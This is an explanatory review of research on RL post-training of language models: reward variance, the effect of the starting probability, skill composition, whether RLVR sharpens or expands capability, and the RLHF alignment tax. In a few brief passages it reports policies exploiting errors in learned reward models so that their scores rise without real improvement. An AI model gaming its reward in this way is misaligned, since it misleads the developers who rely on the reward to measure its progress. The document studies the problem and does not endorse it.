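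Errors in the reward model make a rare response harder to learn. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is good, and the reward model mistakenly gives the same high score to one bad response in 100. Training will then reinforce about ten bad responses for every good one, and drawing more samples won't improve that ratio. The theorems assume that high rewards go to good responses, so they understate this difficulty.

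### Rewards that barely vary

Even an accurate reward model can fail to improve a policy if it gives nearly the same score to all of the policy's usual responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the average squared difference between a sampled response's score and the policy's average score. If the likely responses all score about the average, and better ones are too rare to raise the variance much, the policy gradient is close to zero.

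Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The proof assumes exact gradients, so the bound leaves out the added difficulty of estimating them from samples.

A pass-or-fail reward with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of the responses succeed and about 0.001 when one in 1,000 does. Variance is therefore low when good responses are rare, but it can also be low because the reward model gives similar scores to responses that people would rate quite differently.

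An accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly, because accuracy measures only whether it ranks pairs of responses correctly. A reward model could score three common responses 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in the right order and still give the policy almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while a very inaccurate one can work quickly if it gives one good response a much higher score than the others. Even then, their upper bound on training time grows with the inverse of that response's starting probability.

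They also prove that the best reward model depends on the policy. For example, a reward model might give a high score to one excellent response and the same low score to everything else. It works for a policy that sometimes produces that response, but gives almost no guidance to one that practically never does.

Razin and colleagues tested these predictions by running RLHF on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model that had already been through SFT. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset, and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. All scores were on a common scale, so the variances were comparable.

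The squeezed reward model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five. Training with it raised the ArmoRM score significantly more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models worked better than ArmoRM's own scores, whose variance was 0.256.

After one epoch, improvement in the ArmoRM score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a few reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to separate accuracy from variance, so they aren't evidence that accuracy is generally harmful. With longer training, improvement from the learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse as the policy exploited their errors.

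In a second set of experiments with publicly available reward models, the best reward model differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the ArmoRM score didn't rise correspondingly.

When the base model is weak, a reward model trained to compare much better responses than the policy can write may give all of the policy's attempts similarly low scores. Training the reward model on the policy's own responses may help prevent this. Among the five trained reward models, the one trained entirely on the policy's responses had twice the reward variance of the one trained on none of them (0.630 against 0.314). Rescaling the rewards within each group, as GRPO does, can enlarge small differences, but it also enlarges noise and has no effect when every score is the same.

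### Changing the starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting probability matters, using a behaviour that is easy to recognise, writing one particular 14-word film quotation. They used RLVR, with a positive reward if the quotation appeared in the response and zero if it didn't. Extra text reduced the reward, so the policy couldn't increase its reward by rambling.

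The experiment used three versions of each of four models as starting points. The first was unmodified. The second was trained to produce the quotation more often, using SFT with the quotation in 20% of the examples. The third was trained to give the quotation as little probability as possible. The table shows how often each version produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before and after reinforcement learning.

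| Model | After SFT on the quotation | Unmodified | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

Greater size evidently did not make up for a low starting probability of producing the quotation. The largest of the four models, with 8 billion parameters, never learned it from its unmodified state, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned it easily after SFT.

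These results don't establish a threshold between 0.48% and 3.52%, because the unmodified models with those starting rates also differ in size and pretraining. Comparisons within each model are better controlled, but the starting rates they test are far apart, such as 0.48% and 14.04% for Qwen3-1.7B.

The outcome also depends on when training stops. Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps before its success rate rose sharply. Qwen3-1.7B initially needed roughly seven times as many samples per success, so its run may have ended too early. Clay and colleagues describe that run as a failure, although the model's success rate rose about twentyfold.

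The 0% result shows that the quotation was too rare for these runs to find, though it may still have been possible. A model that produces it once in 5,000 samples on average would have about a 14% chance of producing none in 10,000.

Clay and colleagues then replaced the pass-or-fail reward with one based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the quotation. The reward is

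1 − D / n

where D is the edit distance and n is the length of the longer text. A response that gets half of the quotation right now earns something. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to 48.8%, instead of 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to 7.0%, instead of 0.71%. The unmodified 8-billion-parameter model stayed at 0%.

Partial credit gives the policy little extra reward for correcting a small error. The quotation is 68 characters long, so a version with one wrong letter earns about 0.985, and correcting it adds only about 0.015. Clay and colleagues suggest that this is why Qwen3-1.7B, after SFT on the quotation, did worse with the edit-distance reward than with the pass-or-fail one.

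### Rewarding the steps of a solution

The same pattern appeared on a mathematics problem from the 2025 AIME competition. It asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so either 4x = 3y, which gives 51 pairs, or 3x = −2y, which gives 67. The total is 118, but both cases include the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 117.

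Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, on this one problem. They compared an outcome reward, which depended only on the final answer, with a process reward, which gave credit for intermediate steps. The table shows how often the model answered correctly in 128 samples.

| Starting model | Before RLVR | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
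| After SFT on the correct answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| After suppression of the correct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The process reward made a very large difference for the unmodified model. With the outcome reward, the model gave about 13 correct answers out of 128 instead of 5, a gain too small to be certain. The model might have kept improving with more attempts at the problem.

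The process reward worked because it contained much of the solution. Clay and colleagues listed five milestones, including a correct factorisation, the right relationships between x and y, and the subtraction of the shared pair. A separate 32-billion-parameter language model checked each finished response for these milestones. They were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, so that later steps earned more. An answer of 117 earned 1, and the near miss of 118 earned 0.6. Responses lost points for repetitive reasoning or a missing final answer.

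This is a much more informative signal than most developers could provide, because writing it required someone to solve the problem, break the solution into steps and anticipate the most likely mistake. Doing that for a large and varied set of prompts would take a lot of work or a judge that can assess unfamiliar reasoning. The experiment supports the theory that rewards for intermediate steps shorten the search, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose process reward would do as well.

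The process reward led the suppressed model only part of the way to the solution. Its average score rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the correct answer, 117. A response earns exactly 0.6 for answering 118, or for reaching all five milestones with some other wrong answer. The model may therefore have relearned nearly the whole solution and stopped there because it never sampled the final correction that would have earned more. Its case is also unusual because Clay and colleagues had trained it specifically to avoid the answer, whereas an ordinary weak base model may lack a skill without having learned to avoid it.

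In experiments by Clay and colleagues, the models that improved with partial credit had all produced the target behaviour occasionally beforehand, at rates between 0.31% and 3.92%. Where the starting rate was 0%, partial credit didn't produce a single success either. These results fit a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviours with "vanishing support in the base model".

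### Having every skill but never combining them

A model may have all the skills a task requires and still never combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes judging a base model by two measurements: how often it produces a complete solution, and how reliably it performs each component skill when asked for that skill alone. These measurements define three regimes. In the amplification regime, the model has the skills and sometimes produces complete solutions, which reinforcement learning can make more frequent. In the composition-limited regime, it has the skills but rarely or never combines them. In the acquisition-limited regime, it lacks at least one skill.

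Qu tested the idea with RLVR on three small models, using a task with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. For example, applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and the model earned a reward only if every step was correct.

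Qu used supervised training to control what each model knew before reinforcement learning. The table shows the success rate on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning, averaged over three runs.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
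| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| F only, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |

After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly. But none solved any test problem in 64 attempts, and the two Qwen models learned nothing from reinforcement learning. Adding just 100 examples of combined operations supplied some complete solutions for the reward to reinforce, and reinforcement learning then raised the success rate by 27 to 43 percentage points.

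The exception was Gemma, which went from 0% to 47.6% without any combined examples. Qu checked the training problems and found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts at each. That could mean as few as six successes in 128,000 samples, or about 0.005%, far below the 0.31% from which Qwen2-1.5B failed to learn the film quotation. One difference between the tasks helps explain this. Every problem in Qu's task requires the same skill of carrying one result into the next operation, so a success on one problem can make success on the others more likely.

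The results also raise doubts about measuring skills in isolation. After training on F and then on 300 combined examples, the models scored almost zero when asked to perform G alone, yet they used G correctly within some complete solutions. Reinforcement learning still improved them, even though they lacked a necessary skill by Qu's measurements. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that component skills predict the result of training better than the rate of complete solutions does.

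Qu also has no principled way to set the boundary between regimes, which depends on the task, the training algorithm and the number of samples. But the Gemma result suggests that developers should look for successes on the problems the model will train on, with the same sampling settings and a similar number of attempts as in training. A model that scores zero on a separate test set may still solve a few of the training problems, and training can start from those successes.

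## Can reinforcement learning take a model beyond what its base model could do?

Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model could do on some tasks, but on mathematics and programming it mostly makes the model more reliable at problems the base model could already solve occasionally. Researchers call this sharpening: pass@1 rises, while pass@k at large k stays the same or falls. Expansion means that pass@k rises at large k too. The best evidence of expansion comes from tasks that had little coverage in pretraining but that the model could sometimes solve before reinforcement learning. Almost all experiments on this question use RLVR, because pass@k requires answers that a program can mark right or wrong.

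### Where the base model overtakes

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics experiments mainly used models trained directly from pretrained ones, namely Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to the AIME competition. The largest k was usually 128, 256 or 1,024.

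The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had already been through instruction training.

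To track the change during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
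| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By step 450, pass@1 had more than quadrupled on the training problems, but the model solved about 43 fewer of the new problems when given 256 attempts at each. The losses earlier in training are too small to mean much. Three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared ended 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model's pass@256 on the new problems.

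The two models also solved largely the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a subset of about 50 programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the base model had solved, and solved one that the base model had not.

Loss of variety explains only part of the decline. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k. Adding a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising because the penalty is supposed to keep responses varied, but they tested only one setting.

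Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's responses, had the opposite effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did better than its base model at every k. A network of that size could therefore learn to solve more problems than the base model did, if it was trained on a stronger model's reasoning.

### The few decisions that training changes

Two studies from autumn 2026 looked for the source of the improvement in pass@1. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tracked changes during training with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps.

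Before reinforcement learning, the model gave a correct answer in the required format 5.0% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 17.5%. It also strengthened certain features, and adding those features to the original model's activations raised the rate to 19.2% without any further training. Accuracy changed much less when the grader ignored formatting, so much of the early improvement came from putting answers in the required format. A longer run of 2,000 steps improved the reasoning somewhat, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

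Du and colleagues also collected 29 grade-school problems that a related base model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled from the base model instead, it solved 23.5% of them on the first attempt, 78% within 8 attempts and all 29 within 64. This is a clear example of sharpening, but the first-attempt rate shows that the base model was already close to solving these problems, so we can infer little about harder mathematics.

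Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 harder problems from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2025. RLVR had raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then ran the base and trained models side by side on the same text. The base model sampled each token as usual unless the two models differed on the most probable next token, in which case the program inserted the trained model's choice.

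The program took only about 4% of the tokens from the trained model, yet pass@1 rose to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, was alone enough to raise pass@1 to 13.2%. The base model evidently had most of the skills, since it wrote the other 96% of each solution.

But training did more than make the base model's most probable tokens more likely. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues inserted the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. A sampling method that sharpens the base model's probabilities brought no consistent gain on AIME. The "few decisions" also amount to about 250 tokens in an average response (4% of 6,217), which the base model would have to choose without help.

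The combined system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The trained model therefore didn't have to lose variety to gain accuracy, though avoiding the loss this way takes a lot of compute because two models run at every step.

### Longer training

Sharpening might result from stopping training too soon. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) claim that prolonged reinforcement learning can uncover strategies that base models can't reach even with extensive sampling. To keep the policy exploring, they modify GRPO to skip prompts that give no useful comparison between responses, let the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise faster, and periodically replace the reference model with the latest policy.

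The experiment started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses. It therefore tests whether reinforcement learning can go beyond a distilled model rather than the original pretrained one.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) retested ProRL's models with very large numbers of samples. Four of ProRL's authors also worked on this study, so it was unlikely to be biased against ProRL. For each question, Wu and colleagues recorded whether the starting model and the trained model each found at least one correct answer. Most mathematics questions got 4,096 or 8,192 attempts, and most other questions got 1,024 or 2,048.

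| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Of ProRL's 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics.

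Wu and colleagues also used Reasoning Gym, a collection of logic and puzzle tasks that had been part of ProRL's training. The starting model often answered correctly but in a format the checker rejected, so they clarified the instructions and made the checker more tolerant. Without those changes, learning the format could have looked like learning to solve the puzzles.

On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL succeeded 96% of the time on the first attempt, against 12% for the starting model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, against 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% against 40%. Three tasks, including colouring graphs with 20 points, did show expansion beyond the starting model's abilities, with ProRL still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Wu and colleagues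 suggest that such tasks combine several operations that the starting model could perform separately but seldom got right together.

The 2025 paper *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* offers a way to reconcile these results by dividing training into an early stage that reinforces known solutions and may narrow what the model can solve, and a later stage that explores and can widen it. The runs that Wu and colleagues followed step by step don't show the second stage. On one olympiad benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 after 30 steps, and gained 5 and lost 61 after 300. Three hundred steps may be too few to reach the second stage. ProRL's much longer training also ended in a net loss, though longer training has expanded what models can do on particular tasks.

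Wu and colleagues also trained one base model separately with SFT and RLVR on the same mathematics dataset. SFT maintained or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while RLVR reduced it on four. On Minerva, RLVR scored 40.8% and SFT 36.0% with a single attempt, but with 256 attempts SFT scored 66.9% and RLVR 55.2%. As with distillation, the model could learn to solve more problems by training on solutions it had not generated itself.

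### New combinations of known skills

Critics of the sharpening view argue that a model can learn something new by combining skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model that knows functions f and g separately to work out f(g(x)). The model had to predict the results of string transformations. The paper's datasets on Hugging Face include 500,000 training problems at the first level of composition, another 500,000 at the second, and a test set at the eighth. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models acquire new skills this way, and compare the process to how people build complex skills from simple ones.

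*Composition-RL* (2026) found similar transfer to longer combinations, using pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs instead of the original problems raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 46.4% to 73.7%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58.5% to 78.4%. These are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the models could have solved the same chains without this training if given hundreds of attempts.

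In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) looked at the structure of solutions instead. In their task, Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, (8 − 3) × (6 + 1) makes 35. Each solution forms a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers and use different tree shapes than it had seen in training. It learned balanced trees, like the one in this example, before deep and lopsided ones. This is good evidence that it was reusing parts of earlier solutions.

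Training on separate skills alone has worked less well. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on individual mathematical skills often scored above 69% on those skills, but almost always failed on problems that needed two of them together. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five problems if its SFT data had included chains of two. Without those examples, the model learned nothing from the longer chains, even though it had mastered the individual steps.

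*Select and Improve* presents this result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues, but the training problems differed. Yuan and colleagues' data included the shortest combinations, which a model is more likely to solve by chance, while *Select and Improve* trained on combinations of three or more parts. Qu's experiments gave both outcomes, since only one of the three models found combined solutions by itself. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) concludes that developers should train on combined tasks, because what a model learns from them carries over to the separate skills more readily than the reverse.

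Whether such a gain counts as new depends partly on whether we measure individual steps or whole problems. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time solves the whole problem only about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate per step to 95%, it will solve the problem 36% of the time. For the individual steps, this is sharpening, because the base model could already get each one right. But pass@k on the whole problem would show expansion, because the base model would not have solved it at any practical value of k.

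### Agents that use tools

A model that can search for information may have more to gain from reinforcement learning, because what it finds can change its next step. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* with pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction with a tool. Some questions need more than one round, no matter how many attempts the model gets. For instance, to name the nationality of a film's director, the model may first have to look up who directed it.

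Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, using either reinforcement learning or SFT on expert examples. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts. For questions that required searches, the model could search up to five times per attempt.

| Type of problem | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
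| Mathematics, no tool and no training | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On questions with dependent searches, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved five problems that the untrained model did not, and failed one that the untrained model solved. The two did about equally well with few attempts per question, but the trained model's lead grew as the number of attempts (k) rose to 64. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern for mathematics.

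The numbers are small, though. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. On the mathematics problems, which neither form of training covered, the reinforcement-learning model gained three problems and lost three, which gives an idea of how much the counts can vary. The difference between reinforcement learning and SFT is better supported. With dependent searches, the reinforcement-learning model solved nine problems that the SFT model missed, while the SFT model solved only one that the reinforcement-learning model missed.

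Sixty-four is also a small number of attempts for this comparison, since some base models overtook their RL-trained versions on mathematics only after hundreds. Zhai and colleagues found that the trained model improved mostly at using what it retrieved, rather than at deciding what to search for. By their own account, the expansion came from reweighting strategies the model already had.

### Two conditions for expansion

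Researchers usually can't check what a commercial model learned in pretraining, so they can't tell whether a skill that appears after reinforcement learning is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models. They used artificial word problems as data and measured each problem's difficulty by its number of arithmetic operations.

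Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, it could occasionally solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20. They then trained copies of it with GRPO on problems from different ranges. They counted a solution as correct only if the answer and every intermediate step were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

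On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever problems it trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20, by as much as 42 points. Training on problems that were already familiar or far too hard did not bring the same gains.

They conclude that reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities only under two conditions. Pretraining must have left room for improvement, and the training problems must lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. If the model never succeeds, a developer has to supply the first successes another way, such as through a teacher-guided curriculum.

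A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data covered a particular setting. In pretraining, the model learned to solve long problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but was trained on only the simplest problems in another, such as teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model couldn't transfer its skill to that setting. At 1%, it could, even on problems with 20 operations.

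These conditions explain much of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that Yue and colleagues found sharpening because pretraining covers ordinary mathematics and programming well. They argue that artificial tasks leave more room to improve. ProRL's gains fit the same pattern, since most were outside mathematics.

The Omni-MATH results are harder to explain this way. The base model solved about 10% of those training problems on the first attempt and 67% within 256, so many were at the edge of its competence, yet pass@256 still fell. Pretraining would have to have covered this kind of mathematics too well already, and nobody outside the developer can check that for Qwen2.5. The two conditions are well supported for small models on artificial arithmetic but remain a plausible hypothesis for large models.

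### How far to trust pass@k

A model can reach a correct final answer by faulty reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts and would almost certainly hit it in 8,192. Language models don't guess uniformly, but lucky answers probably help the base model more than the RL-trained one, because the base model's answers vary more. Wu and colleagues found that the entropy of final answers on mathematics problems fell from 1.30 to 0.66 with ProRL's training, or from about 3.7 effective answers per problem to 1.9.

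Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers were just lucky by reading solutions to problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 grade-school problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

Judging whether reasoning is valid is difficult, however. One of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues present as examples of the base model's correct reasoning contains two arithmetic mistakes. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 to twice 234 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors of 100 cancel, so the final answer of 73 is correct. The solution may have passed because its method is sound, but a stricter reader would have rejected it. Wen and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, count only solutions with correct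 reasoning, and RLVR looks better by that measure.

Guessing can't fully explain why base models overtook trained ones. Base models also did so on programming, where it is very hard to pass every test by luck.

Sampling settings can also distort the comparison. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together had 95% of the probability. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. At that temperature the probabilities become 97.5% and 2.5%, and the cutoff then removes the second token, so the model can never choose it. Training makes such uneven probabilities more common, so these settings may only be hiding some solutions that seem lost. The comparison at matched entropy suggests that this effect accounts for a small part of the decline.

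No finite number of failed attempts can prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. Some difficult questions will therefore count as "gained" or "lost" by chance, even if training changed nothing. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why ProRL lost 175 questions and gained 48.

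A useful definition of a model's capability boundary needs a limit on k, the number of attempts per problem, and that limit depends on the purpose. Zhai and colleagues formally define the boundary as the set of problems a model could eventually solve with unlimited sampling. Since a language model gives every finite response some probability, that set would include every problem with a finite answer.

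Whether reinforcement learning has added an ability depends on k, the number of attempts the model is allowed. Someone who asks a question once will rarely benefit from a success that appears once in a thousand attempts. A mathematician with an automatic proof checker might benefit a great deal, because the checker can pick out the one valid proof. For a developer planning further reinforcement learning, the relevant k is roughly the number of responses that training will sample. The rise from 12% to 96% on graph colouring is therefore a large new ability for the person who asks once, but for the mathematician and the developer, the starting model already had it.

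### What follows for RLHF

Sharpening should carry over to RLHF more readily than expansion. RLHF also reinforces the model's own samples, usually with a stronger constraint to stay close to the reference model. It usually follows SFT, which may already have caused some of the narrowing. Most requests to an assistant are about subjects that pretraining covers well, so the first of the two conditions for expansion would rarely be met.

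Expansion also depends on rewards that stay reliable through long training, and rewards from a learned reward model often don't. Human raters would also have to judge responses at the edge of the model's competence, where raters are more likely to make mistakes. RLHF might still produce new combinations of familiar qualities, such as an answer that is both technically precise and easy for a child to follow, but none of these studies tested that.

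The models in these comparisons mostly have 32 billion parameters or fewer. No laboratory appears to have published pass@k results for both a 2026 frontier model and its base model. Without that comparison, high scores from frontier models don't settle the dispute, because sharpening and expansion both raise pass@1, and a new release may also differ from its predecessor in pretraining data, SFT and the tools it can use.

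## What happens when the same training is given to weaker base models?

A weaker base model usually ends with lower scores than a stronger one given the same training. How much each model gains is harder to predict. A model that sometimes succeeds and still has plenty to learn can gain more than a larger model that starts closer to the maximum score. A model that almost never succeeds gains little or nothing, and may lose abilities it had. Studies of human-preference training mostly compare models of different sizes, and size is only a rough guide to strength. Some studies of RLVR have varied the pretraining itself, which tests the effect of the base model more directly.

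### A small trained model against a large untrained one

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with RLHF, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. This result looks like evidence that the base model hardly matters.

In the InstructGPT paper, contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no RLHF. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors still preferred the trained one 71% of the time, even when GPT-3 was prompted to follow instructions. The comparison across sizes therefore mostly shows how poorly a model follows instructions without RLHF. To test how much the base model matters, researchers have to give both base models the same training and then compare them.

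The small model benefited from both the human demonstrations in its SFT stage and a reward model with 6 billion parameters, more than four times its size. OpenAI used the same size of reward model for every policy.

The type of request also mattered. Contractors labeled about 57% of the prompts as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering. A model with 1.3 billion parameters can probably produce an acceptable list of ideas fairly often, so it was a strong enough base model for RLHF on such requests. It did worse on tasks that depended on knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers, the InstructGPT models generally improved on GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter version scored slightly below a GPT-3 model of the same size.

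### The alignment tax

Preference training can lower a model's scores on other tasks, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. During RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues saw scores drop below GPT-3's on two tests of reading comprehension, on a test of choosing sensible continuations and on French-to-English translation. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining into the updates, which adds one term to the RLHF objective:

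γ · E[log π(z)]

Here z is text from the pretraining data, and γ sets the weight of the extra term, which rewards the policy for still predicting such text well. Contractors liked the responses about as much with the term as without it.

The size of the tax depends on the model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports average accuracy over seven benchmarks covering general knowledge, school science and language prediction. Without examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average for small models and raised it for large ones. With examples, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored about the same before and after RLHF.

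Worked examples in a prompt show a model what sort of answer to give. The large models gained from RLHF only when those examples were missing, so RLHF probably made them better at recognising what sort of answer a question needed and added little to their knowledge. RLHF for helpfulness also raised the coding scores of models already fine-tuned on code, and Bai and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the models presumably followed instructions better.

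Small models may lose more of their existing skills during RLHF because they have fewer parameters to store both those skills and the new behaviour, so each update disturbs more of what the model had already learned. The benchmark averages are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

An earlier study, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), similarly found that modest interventions to make a model more helpful, honest and harmless brought larger benefits as models grew, and did not harm the performance of large models. It also found that learning to rank responses by preference often improved faster with model size than learning to imitate good responses. A developer with a small model may therefore get a weaker policy and, if the reward model is equally small, less accurate rankings of its responses.

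### Gains and final scores

In late 2024, *Does RLHF Scale?* reported a quite different relation between model size and the benefit of RLHF. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained GLM policies with 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters, using the same reward model and method for each. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain fell steadily as the policy grew, from 4.4 points at 9 billion parameters to 1.9 at 200 billion.

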